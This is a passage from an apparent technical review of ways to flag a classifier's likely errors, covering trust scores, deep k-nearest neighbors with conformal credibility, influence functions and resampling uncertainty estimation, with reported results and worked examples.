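The trust score and the 1-nearest-neighbor ratio both use distances to the classes. The main difference is that the trust score also uses the classifier's prediction, so its advantage came at least partly from cases in which the classifier and the nearest examples disagreed.

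Two features of the design slightly favored the trust score. First, Jiang and colleagues tuned α by cross-validation on the training set, choosing the value that best detected errors when the number of flagged predictions matched the expected number of errors, while softmax confidence had no setting to tune. Second, they left out calibrated confidence because calibration usually does not change the ranking of predictions. The logit adjustments that Cattelan and Silva later tested do change the ranking and might have given a stronger baseline.

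They also presented their results as curves, not as AUROC or AURC, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with later work. Each curve shows one score used alone, so the UCI tests don't show how much the trust score adds to a system that already uses confidence.

### Longer training and larger images

Jiang and colleagues then tested how the trust score's advantage over confidence changes as a classifier improves. They trained a neural network on Digits, a small dataset of handwritten digits, for increasing numbers of steps and compared the scores at each stage, again over 20 runs. The trust score outperformed confidence throughout, but by less as the network became more accurate. They concluded that the trust score adds less when the model is better. A likely reason is that further training first removes the mistakes that the nearest training examples would have corrected.

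The hardest tests used four image datasets and convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers. One of the datasets, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers. The error counts in the table follow from the accuracy and the size of the test set.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Test accuracy | Errors in the test set | Trust score against confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
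| MNIST | 10 | about 6,000 | 99.07% | 93 | little or no gain |
| SVHN | 10 | about 7,300 | 95.45% | about 1,180 | little or no gain |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 93.56% | 644 | little or no gain |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 70.48% | 2,952 | essentially negative |

They computed distances in three feature spaces from each network: the logits, the layer just before them (128 activations for MNIST and 512 for the other datasets), and that same layer reduced to 20 dimensions by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The choice of layer made little difference, and filtering with a positive α did not help.

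In an earlier version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues reported stronger results for the trust score. They trained networks of varying accuracy on MNIST and reported that the trust score consistently beat the baselines, by a wider margin for the weaker networks. They also reported gains on ImageNet, using ten intermediate layers of Inception-v3, and found that layers closer to the logits worked better. For the published version, they replaced these tests with the four datasets in the table and limited their main claim to data of low to medium dimension. The two sets of MNIST results don't necessarily conflict, since the earlier networks varied in accuracy and the later one was 99% accurate.

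### Why dimension matters

The theory gives one reason to expect the trust score to work poorly in high dimensions. The bound on ε, the error in locating each class's dense region, shrinks no faster than n^(−1/2D), where n is the number of examples and D the number of features. At that rate, halving the bound takes 2^(2D) times as many examples. That is a factor of 16 with two features, about a million with ten and about a trillion with twenty, and an MNIST image has 784 features, one per pixel.

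If the data lie on or near a surface of d dimensions, d replaces D in the theorem's rate, even when some noise fills the whole space. Images of handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so Jiang and colleagues regarded the result as encouraging for high-dimensional data. But the rate is still slow when d is ten or more, and a class in CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images.

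A second reason is that irrelevant features obscure differences in distance. Suppose that, counting only the informative features, an input lies 1 unit from class A and 2 units from class B, so a prediction of A scores 2.0. Adding 500 features unrelated to the class, each of which adds 0.1 on average to the squared distance, raises the squared distances from 1 and 4 to about 51 and 54. The distances become 7.14 and 7.35, and the score falls to 1.03. If the irrelevant differences follow a bell curve, their total contribution to the squared distance also varies by about 3 from one stored example to the next. That is as large as the gap between the two squared distances, so class B can easily end up closer than class A.

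Dimension may not fully explain the poor image results, because the experiments did not vary it independently. Reducing 512 activations to 20 left the results much the same. High accuracy is a plausible cause on MNIST, where the network made 93 errors in 10,000, but it cannot explain the CIFAR-100 results, where the network was wrong on almost 30% of the images. The feature spaces also came from the networks whose predictions the score was meant to check. If a network confuses an input with another class, the input probably lies near that class in the network's later layers, so its neighbors there would tend to belong to the wrongly predicted class.

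Seldon's documentation recommends the score for low to medium-dimensional data and suggests first compressing images with PCA or an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input from a short code). Jiang and colleagues' results support the first recommendation, but their PCA experiment gives little reason to expect much from compression alone. These findings date from 2018 and from networks of that period. Later researchers tested the trust score on other models and in other feature spaces. Some combined similarities to the neighbors in every class with the classifier's own output, as in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022).

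### What the reviewers questioned

The conference that accepted the paper published its three reviews, which were of the earlier version. All three reviewers saw merit in the idea, but two asked questions that matter for anyone who wants to use the score.

One reviewer objected to the name "trust score" because research on automation defines trust as a person's attitude towards a system, and the score does not involve the user. The reviewer added that users would not know how to interpret a value from an open-ended range. Converting the score to a percentile makes it easier to read, but a prediction at the 90th percentile does not have a 90% chance of being correct. If a classifier is right 99% of the time, even a prediction at the 20th percentile is probably right. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer still advised against calling the score "trust".

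The same reviewer found it strange that Jiang and colleagues computed percentiles from the test set, and thought the training set would be a more natural choice. Using the test set does no harm when comparing two rankings, since only the order matters. But a hospital must fix its cut-off before the next patient arrives. Training examples would be a poor basis for the cut-off, because a stored example is at distance zero from its own class and gets an enormous score when the method uses the nearest example. Labelled examples left out of both the classifier's training data and the reference set would avoid the problem.

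The reviewer also asked which values of α the authors had used, and another asked how sensitive the score was to k. The published paper describes how they selected α on the UCI data and states that it was zero on the images. It keeps k at 10 throughout, so its experiments don't show how a different k would affect the score. The reviewer who asked about k also admitted to not following all the proofs, while the third reviewer judged the analysis correct.

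Both of the more critical reviewers wondered whether a good trust score should lead to a better classifier. One asked how accurate the modified nearest-neighbor classifier was, since it could replace the original if it were right more often. The other raised the two-class case. If 30 of the 50 lowest-scoring predictions are wrong, swapping all 50 labels would leave 20 errors instead of 30, so the score could be used to correct the classifier as well as flag its mistakes. With more classes, this is harder because the nearest rival class may also be wrong.

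## Deep k-nearest neighbors and agreement across a network's layers

The trust score measures distances in one feature space, but a neural network has many, because each layer turns the input into a new vector. Deep k-nearest neighbors (deep kNN), introduced by Papernot and McDaniel (2018), finds an input's nearest training examples at every layer and counts how many of them have a label other than the predicted one.

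They reason that a mistake must arise at some point inside the network. If the network labels a photograph of a cat "dog", some layer must have moved it away from the cats and towards the dogs, so the labels of its neighbors should change between the early and late layers. This assumes that an input starts out among examples of its own class, which is only roughly true. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) classified MNIST digits by a vote of their nearest neighbors in raw pixels, without any network, and mislabeled about 4% of them.

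### From neighbor labels to a prediction

After training, deep kNN passes every training example through the network and stores each layer's output with the example's label. For a new input z, the method works as follows:

1. It computes the output for z at each of the network's layers.
2. At each layer λ, it finds the k stored examples with the most similar outputs and collects their labels in a list, Ω_λ.
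3. For each candidate class j, it counts the labels in all the lists that differ from j. This count is the nonconformity of class j.
4. It turns each count into a p-value by comparing it with the counts for a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the network did not train on.
5. It predicts the class with the largest p-value.

The nonconformity is

α(z, j) = Σ_λ (number of labels in Ω_λ that are not j)

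For every calibration example, the method computes the nonconformity of its true label and stores the result in a set A. The p-value of class j is then

p_j(z) = (number of values in A that are at least α(z, j)) / (number of values in A)

Deep kNN also gives each prediction a credibility, which is the largest p-value, and a confidence, which is one minus the second-largest p-value. This confidence is unrelated to softmax confidence, so "conformal confidence" is a clearer name for it.

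The method's answer replaces the network's own and can differ from it. The method also adds a search at every layer, and a single early layer can have tens of thousands of activations. Papernot and McDaniel therefore used locality-sensitive hashing to quickly find a shortlist of similar vectors, and compared the input only with those. After a parameter search, they chose k = 75 and calibration sets of 750 or 850 examples taken from the test data.

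### An example with three layers

Suppose a network has three layers and k is 5. A new photograph has the following neighbors:

| Layer | Neighbors labelled "cat" | Neighbors labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 4 |

The nonconformity is 4 for cat and 11 for dog. If 3 of 20 calibration examples have a nonconformity of at least 4 and none reaches 11, the p-value is 3/20 = 0.15 for cat and 0 for dog. The prediction is therefore "cat", with a conformal confidence of 1.0 and a credibility of 0.15.

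The conformal confidence is 1.0 because no calibration example fits its true label as badly as the photograph fits "dog". The credibility is low because only 15% of the calibration examples have as little support for their true label as the photograph has for "cat". "Cat" is the best available label, but the photograph is unusual for a cat.

Conformal confidence can be high without a clear majority among the neighbors. Suppose another photograph has 8 cat neighbors and 7 dog neighbors, which gives a nonconformity of 7 for cat and 8 for dog. If one calibration example reaches 7 and none reaches 8, the conformal confidence is again 1.0, although the neighbors are almost evenly split. Only the credibility, now 0.05, indicates a problem. Papernot and McDaniel found that conformal confidence was high for a large majority of inputs and focused their tests on credibility.

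The nonconformity score gives every layer the same weight, so four disagreeing neighbors in the first layer, where similarity may depend on color or simple shapes, count as much as four in the last. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a measure that does depend on the layer, called "prediction depth". It uses a nearest-neighbor classifier at each layer, and the depth is roughly the layer from which their predictions settle on the network's final answer. Prediction depth is meant to measure how difficult an input is, which is related to the chance of an error but not the same.

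### What the p-value does not promise

The p-values come from conformal prediction, a statistical framework that attaches guarantees to any classifier's output. If the calibration examples and new inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, a system that keeps every class with a p-value above 0.05 leaves out the true class at most about 5% of the time. *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) explains that this lets a user control the number of errors over many predictions, up to statistical fluctuations.

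For the guarantee to hold exactly, the new input must count as one of the examples. *Learning by Transduction* (2013) therefore divides by the number of known examples plus one in its confidence formula. If we add one to the numerator and denominator of the deep kNN formula, the p-values in the first example become 4/21 = 0.19 for cat and 1/21 = 0.05 for dog. The conformal confidence falls from 1.0 to 0.95, which is more reasonable because 20 examples cannot establish certainty. With 750 calibration examples, the correction is negligible.

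The guarantee does not give the probability that a particular prediction is right. A p-value is not the probability that a label is true, although Papernot and McDaniel describe the p-value behind conformal confidence as the probability that some label other than the predicted one is true. Similarly, a credibility of 0.15 does not mean that the prediction has a 15% chance of being right.

Suppose a classifier is right on 990 of 1,000 inputs. By the definition of the p-value, the true class has a p-value of 0.15 or less for about 150 of them. At most 10 of these are errors, so at least 140 are correct predictions with a credibility of 0.15 or less. This classifier's predictions with credibility that low are therefore right more than 90% of the time.

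Sitawarin and Wagner's results on MNIST show the same effect. They rebuilt deep kNN with k = 75 and 750 calibration examples, and it classified 98.8% of the test images correctly. When they rejected every prediction with a credibility below 0.1 and counted the rejected images as failures, accuracy fell to 91.2%. The cut-off therefore rejected correct predictions on about 7.7% of all test images. Only 1.2% of all predictions were wrong, so errors made up at most about 13% of the rejected predictions.

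The calibration step cannot improve error detection, because the credibility depends only on the nonconformity of the predicted class, and an input with more disagreeing neighbors never gets a higher credibility than one with fewer. The step can only create ties, as histogram binning does for softmax confidence. If no calibration example has a nonconformity of exactly 5, for instance, inputs with 5 and 6 disagreeing neighbors get the same credibility.

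The largest tie is at a credibility of 1. An input whose neighbors all agree has a nonconformity of zero, and every calibration example has a nonconformity of at least zero, so the input's credibility is always 1. Sitawarin and Wagner found that about 55% of ordinary MNIST images had a credibility between 0.9 and 1, and that the mean was 0.66. If that 55% were ties at 1 and the rest were spread evenly between 0 and 0.45, the mean would be 0.65, so ties can account for nearly all of the pattern.

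### The original tests

Papernot and McDaniel tested deep kNN on MNIST, on the house numbers of SVHN and on GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs in 43 classes. They first checked that replacing the softmax layer did not make the classifier less accurate:

| Dataset | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of deep kNN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| SVHN | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| GTSRB | 93.4% | 93.6% |

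The similar accuracies suggest that the neighbors and the network mostly gave the same answers. On MNIST, Sitawarin and Wagner's version of Deep kNN was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the network alone, which was right on 99.2% of images. That difference is about 38 extra errors on their 9,250 test images.

Papernot and McDaniel then drew reliability diagrams, which group predictions by score and plot the accuracy of each group. Softmax confidence looked better calibrated than credibility on all three datasets. They argued that the diagrams were misleading because softmax confidence was above 0.8 for almost all inputs, whereas credibility scores were spread over more of their range, especially on SVHN, which has more images that are hard to classify.

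Using more of the range does not necessarily make a score better calibrated, though. The calculation above shows why credibility must give low values to many correct predictions. The diagrams suggest that softmax is better calibrated on ordinary test images, but they do not establish which score detects errors better.

The case for credibility rests more on unfamiliar inputs. Papernot and McDaniel gave the MNIST network images of letters from a dataset called NotMNIST, and gave the SVHN network the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They also rotated each network's own test images by 45 degrees. The table shows the mean of each score:

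| Network trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean softmax confidence | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | Animals and vehicles | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

Credibility is much lower than softmax confidence in every row, but these averages don't show how well credibility ranks individual predictions. A lower average on unfamiliar inputs is useful only if ordinary inputs score higher, and credibility is also lower than softmax confidence on ordinary inputs. Rescaling softmax confidence can produce a similar gap without changing the order of the predictions. For example, raising each confidence to the fifth power would turn 0.99 into 0.95 and 0.33 into 0.004.

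The averages also give little information about ordinary errors. The letters, animals and vehicles test out-of-distribution detection, and the means for the rotated images combine right and wrong predictions. Papernot and McDaniel did not report an AUROC for errors on the ordinary test images, which would have measured this directly. Later work found inputs that defeat the method.

Papernot and McDaniel also examined individual errors by searching MNIST and SVHN for test images to which deep kNN assigned, with high credibility, a class different from the dataset's label. In the examples they show, the label was either wrong or ambiguous. One SVHN image of a 5 was labelled 1, and one MNIST digit seemed to be a 5 that the writer had changed to a 0. Any test of error detection counts these predictions as errors, so a support score can lose AUROC by giving a correct prediction a high score. The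 same search found no mislabelled images in GTSRB.

Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbors to explain a mistake by a larger network trained on ImageNet. The network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training images from the predicted class showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air near the top of the picture. When they cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbors were tennis players, mostly in white on a green background. The neighbors suggest which features led to the mistake. But the search covered only the predicted class, so it could not show whether images of other classes were closer. A support score would need that information to flag the error.

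### Conformity in text classifiers

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied deep kNN to text. They used the share of neighbors, over all layers, that belong to the predicted class. They call this share conformity, and in terms of the nonconformity it is

conformity = 1 − α(z, predicted class) / (number of layers × k)

In the cat example it is 1 − 4/15 = 0.73, much higher than the credibility of 0.15 because it is not relative to a calibration set. Wallace and colleagues describe the stored labels as the network's predictions for the training examples, whereas Papernot and McDaniel stored the true labels. The difference matters only for training examples that the network gets wrong. If the input's neighbors are examples that the network wrongly assigned to the predicted class, Wallace and colleagues' version counts them as support.

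On five tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, deep kNN changed the accuracy of two types of network by at most 0.4 points. On a sixth task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 81.0% accuracy against 81.2% for softmax.

They mainly wanted to find which words led to a prediction. The usual method removes one word at a time and measures how much the softmax confidence falls, but they measured the fall in conformity. In film reviews with an average of 20 words, this highlighted 3.7 words per review, against 5.8 for softmax confidence. They also inserted "terribly" before a word of praise in 66 positive sentences, as in "terribly impressive", and ranked the words in each sentence from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.7 under softmax confidence and 7.9 under conformity, so conformity was less likely to treat it as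 negative regardless of context.

These results show that conformity reacts less to unimportant words, but not that it ranks errors well. Conformity is stable partly because it saturates. For one of the networks, the search covered four layers and returned 300 neighbors in total. If all 300 support a prediction before and after a word is removed, conformity stays at 1 and the word appears to have no effect. Wallace and colleagues saw this with reviews that express the same opinion in several ways. Saturation also limits error detection, because a wrong prediction with 300 agreeing neighbors gets the same score as the best-supported correct predictions.

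Converting conformity into a calibrated p-value did not improve their explanations. They also found that the neighbors, which had been easy to interpret for images, were not readable as explanations for text.

*NObSP* (2026) calls the same share, computed over a single set of neighbors, "neighborhood class purity" and proposes it as a complement to softmax confidence. High confidence with low purity would be a sign of overconfidence. A purity near 1/C, where C is the number of classes, indicates an ambiguous region. The share is zero when no neighbor has the predicted label.

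In *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) tested whether label agreement helps rank errors on text tasks. They fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, and found each input's 32 nearest training examples in the last layer. They then multiplied the logits by a weight that increases when the neighbors are close and when more of them have the predicted label. A low weight lowers the confidence, as a high temperature does in temperature scaling. To isolate the effect of the labels, they also ran a version that used only the distances.

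The table shows excess AURC in their units, averaged over five runs. Lower is better.

| Task | Softmax confidence | With neighbor distances | With distances and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10.6 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Sentence inference | 31.3 | 30.2 | 23.8 |
| Named entities | 21.9 | 17.6 | 20.1 |

On film reviews and sentence inference, the full method cut the excess AURC by about a quarter, and most of the gain on sentence inference came from the labels. The AUROC changed much less, rising from 98.4 to 98.6 on film reviews and from 97.0 to 97.2 on sentence inference. On named entities, where the model marks the names of people, organizations and places, using the labels made the ranking worse than using distances alone. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that uneven class sizes or a large number of classes may be responsible.

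They also tested the film-review model on restaurant reviews. Adding the labels barely changed the average weight of correct predictions, from 0.49 to 0.50, but lowered that of wrong predictions from 0.41 to 0.27. The labels therefore helped by lowering confidence in errors, as a support score should. This result is for only one layer combined with softmax, so it doesn't show that searching every layer is worthwhile.

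### Do more layers help to rank errors?

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested density-aware calibration, which uses every layer. It measures the average distance from the input to its neighbors at each layer, ignoring their labels, and uses a weighted sum of these distances as the temperature for that input. The method reduced the expected calibration error on sentence inference from 8.4% to 1.4%, but its AUROC was 96.9, compared with 97.0 for softmax confidence. Its excess AURC was worse on film reviews and sentence inference, though the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. It took 785 seconds to process the sentence inference test set, compared with 8 seconds for softmax and 9 for their own last-layer method.

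*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) compares a layer-wise agreement score directly with softmax confidence. The score uses clusters of training examples instead of individual neighbors, which takes less computation. The method compresses each layer's activations and groups them into clusters, then uses the labels of the training examples in each cluster to estimate the class probabilities at that layer. It compares an input's estimates across all layers with the typical pattern for its predicted class, which comes from training examples that the network classified correctly and confidently. A high score means that the input's estimates closely match that pattern.

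They tested the score on CIFAR-100 with VGG16, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. They measured AUROC and the share of errors accepted at the cut-off that accepts 95% of correct predictions.

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, layer agreement | Errors accepted, softmax | Errors accepted, layer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 77.0% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 65% | 63% |
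| ViT-B/16 | 86.6% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 57% | 55% |

Softmax confidence has the higher AUROC for both networks, so it ranks errors better overall. Layer agreement accepts slightly fewer errors at the one cut-off Capelli and colleagues chose. For VGG16, the difference is two points, or about 46 of its 2,300 errors on the 10,000 test images. Capelli and colleagues consider this lower share more important in practice, but a gap this small could easily come from chance, and their table doesn't report variation between runs.

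They reviewed deep kNN but did not include it in the comparison, so the result is evidence about layer agreement in general rather than about credibility. They did test a detector designed for unfamiliar and manipulated inputs, which measures how far activations lie from each class's training examples. Its AUROC for ordinary errors was between 0.46 and 0.72, and the version that used several layers was better than the last-layer version on VGG16 but worse on ViT-B/16.

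Capelli and colleagues also measured how well the scores separate ordinary images from unfamiliar ones. With VGG16, layer agreement had an AUROC of 0.85 for photographs of places and 0.81 for house numbers, compared with 0.84 and 0.82 for softmax confidence. With ViT-B/16, layer agreement had an AUROC of 0.88 for places, compared with 0.84 for softmax confidence, and both had 0.90 for house numbers. These differences are much smaller than the gaps between the averages that Papernot and McDaniel reported. The methods differ, so this does not refute their result, but it shows why a low average score on unfamiliar inputs is weak evidence of a better ranking.

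Agreement between layers can also serve as a signal without any training examples. *MICE for CATs* (2025) applies it to language models that call external tools, such as a search engine. The method decodes an answer from each intermediate layer and measures how similar it is to the final output. A small classifier then combines these similarities with the model's confidence to estimate whether the tool call is correct. With logistic regression as the classifier, confidence alone did about as well as the combinations. For two of the models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, it did better than the similarities from all layers without confidence. But with a random forest, confidence alone did very badly, and adding the later layers helped more than adding the earlier ones. The layers' apparent benefit therefore depends partly on how well the classifier uses the confidence.

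## Influence functions as a measure of training support

Neighbor scores use closeness as a proxy for a training example's effect on the model. A more direct test would be to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the predictions, but doing this for each of 50,000 training examples would take 50,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the effect of such a deletion without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them from statistics, where researchers had long used them to find the data points that most affect a fitted linear model.

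### From one training example to one test loss

Training searches for the parameters that minimize the average loss over the n training examples. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss (the list of its slopes, one for each parameter) is zero. Suppose one training example z gets a little extra weight ε. The gradient at the old parameters becomes ε·g_z, where g_z is the gradient of the loss on z. To reach the new minimum, where the gradient is zero again, the parameters must shift by about −ε H⁻¹ g_z, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move.

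The loss on a test input then changes by the product of this shift and the test input's own gradient, g_test. Deleting z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so

change in test loss when z is deleted ≈ (1/n) · g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

The influence of a training example z on the test input is g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z. It is positive if z is helpful, meaning that deleting z would raise the test loss, and negative if z is harmful. Koh and Liang's formula has the opposite sign because it gives the effect on the test loss of adding weight to z.

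The test gradient shows which parameter changes would raise the loss on the test input, and how steeply. The training gradient shows how strongly z pulls on the parameters, and it is near zero for an example that the model fits almost perfectly. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a parameter change, which is small if the other training examples constrain the parameter tightly and large if they constrain it loosely. For example, in a model with one parameter, 1,000 training examples, a test gradient of 0.5 and a training gradient of 4, deleting the example raises the test loss by 0.001 if H is 2 and by 0.02 if H is 0.1.

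The Hessian is the main computational obstacle. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which would take about four terabytes to store. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix by approximating H⁻¹ g_test using Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They then multiply the result by the gradient of every training example, so each test input still requires a pass over the whole training set.

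"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" checked its influence estimates by deleting training examples and retraining. For a logistic regression on MNIST digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely for the 500 most influential examples. For a small convolutional network that had not finished training, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples.

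Their experiments also show how influence differs from closeness. In a model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, some training images of a 7 made the model less likely to recognize a particular test 7. A neighbor score would have counted such an image as support if it were close enough to the test image. In an image network trained to tell dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognize a photograph of a fish showed dogs.

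### The missing test label

The influence formula includes the gradient of the test loss, which depends on the true label. That label is unknown when a classifier receives a new input, so the formula cannot be used as written to score the reliability of the prediction.

Koh and Liang also tested a model with little training support for one group of patients. They trained it to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who did not return, leaving four children, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other training patient. The child who did not return was strongly helpful and the three who did were strongly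 harmful, so the influences pointed to the cause of the error.

This analysis used the true label. In a two-class model, switching the test label reverses the sign of every influence. If the model's wrong prediction replaces the true label, the three returning children become helpful and the fourth becomes harmful, so the error looks well supported. The same four patients still dominate, which could serve as a warning that the prediction rests on very little data, but Koh and Liang did not test this use.

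Using the predicted label also makes influence shrink as confidence rises. For the softmax loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is p − y, where p is the vector of class probabilities and y has a 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. In the last layer, each logit is the product of a weight vector w_k and the penultimate features h, so the gradient with respect to w_k is (p_k − y_k)·h. If we replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which amounts to ignoring it, the influence in the last layer becomes

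influence = [(p_test − y_test) · (p_z − y_z)] × [h_test · h_z]

The first bracket multiplies the network's error on the test input by its error on the training example, so it depends heavily on confidence. The second measures how similar the two inputs are in feature space, as a neighbor search does.

Suppose a two-class network makes one prediction with a confidence of 0.98 and another with 0.60. With the predicted label as y, their error vectors are (−0.02, 0.02) and (−0.40, 0.40). A training example of the predicted class has a feature similarity of 0.8 to both inputs. The network gives it a probability of 0.90, so its error vector is (−0.10, 0.10). Its influence is the dot product of the error vectors times the similarity, which is 0.004 × 0.8 = 0.0032 for the confident prediction and 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064 for the unsure one. The influence on the unsure prediction is 20 times larger, although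 the training example is equally similar to both inputs.

If we read high influence as strong support, the network's least confident predictions will tend to look best supported, which is backwards. If we read it as a sign that the prediction is sensitive to the data, and therefore doubtful, the ranking is sensible but largely repeats softmax confidence. A wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.98 then looks safe under both scores. If we computed its error vector with the true label, it would be (0.98, −0.98), 49 times as long as with the predicted label, and the error would be obvious.

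This dependence remains when the Hessian is restored. In a two-class network, the test gradient in every layer contains the factor (1 − confidence), so the influence does too, whatever the Hessian is. With K classes, the length of the error vector is between √(K/(K − 1)) and √2 times (1 − confidence). For ten classes, the multiplier is between 1.05 and 1.41, so confidence still largely determines the length. An influence score could therefore rank errors much better than chance without adding any information beyond softmax confidence.

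### Normalized influence

The training example's own error has a similar effect. An example whose label the network gives a probability of 0.50 has 500 times the error of one at 0.999, so a few badly fitted examples can dominate the influence on many different inputs. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) found this in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The five most helpful training examples for each of 10,000 test images made 50,000 selections, but these included only 4,869 different examples, to which the network gave a mean probability of 0.51.

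Their remedy, relative influence, divides the influence of each training example by its overall effect on the model. One version divides by the length of H⁻¹ g_z, the shift in the parameters that the example causes. The other divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself. On the same network, about 26,430 different examples then filled the places, with a mean probability of 0.93. Barshan and colleagues wanted examples that would explain a prediction to a user and did not test whether relative influence finds errors.

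The division makes training examples comparable for one test input, but error detection requires comparing different test inputs. The test gradient keeps its length, so predictions with different confidences still can't be compared. Dividing by the length of the test gradient as well gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The table continues the example above, with the identity matrix as the Hessian and feature vectors of length 1.

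| Score | Prediction at 0.98 | Prediction at 0.60 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain influence | 0.0032 | 0.064 | 20 |
| Relative influence | 0.023 | 0.45 | 20 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The cosine between gradients no longer depends on the confidence, but in the last layer of a two-class network it is little more than a neighbor score. Its sign shows whether the training example has the predicted label, and its size is the cosine similarity of the features. Any advantage over an ordinary neighbor search would have to come from the Hessian or from the gradients of earlier layers.

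With many classes, the cosine can give very little weight to training examples from rival classes. Suppose the network spreads the remaining probability evenly over the classes it did not choose, for both the test input and the training example. If the two labels agree, the error vectors have a cosine of 1. If they differ, the cosine is −1/(K − 1), or about −0.01 with 100 classes. A training example of a crane right next to an input labelled "heron" then hardly counts against the prediction. It counts heavily only if the softmax output already has "crane" as a strong second choice. The trust score would reflect the nearby crane in both cases.

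*Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a small three-class network. Clean training examples almost always helped other clean examples of their own class but often had negligible influence on other classes. Mislabelled examples had a small, noisy effect on other classes.

### Mislabelled training examples

"Error detection" in that title means finding wrong labels in the training data, not wrong predictions. The usual influence score for this task is self-influence, g_zᵀ H⁻¹ g_z, which estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if the model were trained without it. The score uses the label given in the training data, so every quantity in the calculation is known.

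Koh and Liang tested self-influence on a spam filter trained on 4,147 emails. They flipped 10% of the labels, then inspected the emails in order of self-influence and corrected any wrong labels. This restored the filter's accuracy with fewer inspections than checking emails at random or checking those with the highest training loss first. The result held over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels.

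A score that finds mislabelled training emails may not find misclassified new ones. A new input was not used in training, so it has no contribution to remove. The formula can still be computed with the predicted label. For the last layer of a two-class network, with the identity as the Hessian, it gives 2 × (1 − confidence)² × (squared length of the features). If all feature vectors have the same length, ranking inputs by this score is equivalent to ranking them by softmax confidence.

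*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) uses "trust score" for any score that ranks training examples by how probable their given label is, which is unrelated to the distance ratio of the same name. George and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell a wrong label from a rare but correct one where data are sparse and labels are mixed. Self-influence has this problem because both kinds of example tend to have a high loss.

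Self-influence could still help error detection indirectly, by finding mislabelled examples to remove from the reference set before a neighbor search.

### Resampling uncertainty estimation

Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, avoid the missing label by using the gradient of the model's output instead of its loss. Their method, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), estimates how much a prediction would vary if the model had been trained on different samples of the same kind of data. The classical way to find out is the bootstrap, which draws n examples from the training set with replacement, refits the model, and repeats this many times. RUE replaces the refitting with influence estimates:

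1. It computes the gradient of the loss for every training example and multiplies the gradients by the inverse Hessian. This gives the shift in the parameters that each example causes.
2. It draws a bootstrap sample and counts how often each example appears in it.
3. It adjusts the trained parameters by the shifts, according to how far each count is from one.
4. It predicts the test input with the adjusted parameters.
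5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 and uses the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty score.

For a large training set, Schulam and Saria show that the squared score is approximately

σ²(x) ≈ Σ_i r_i² · k(x, x_i)

Here r_i is the model's error on training example i, and k is the square of ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(x_i), a similarity based on the gradients of the model's output f. The score is high when the model fits similar training examples badly, and tends to be high where the training data constrain the model weakly.

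Suppose three training examples have errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. An input with similarities of 1, 1 and 0.01 to them gets a score of √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3. An input with similarities of 0.01, 0.01 and 1 gets a score of 2.0, because it most resembles the example with the largest error.

Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight regression datasets, where the model predicts a number, such as the strength of concrete. The model was a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. They split each dataset randomly 20 times, with about 600 training examples per split for the four larger datasets. They counted a prediction as wrong if it missed the true value by more than a set tolerance, and measured the AUROC at tolerances from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the errors.

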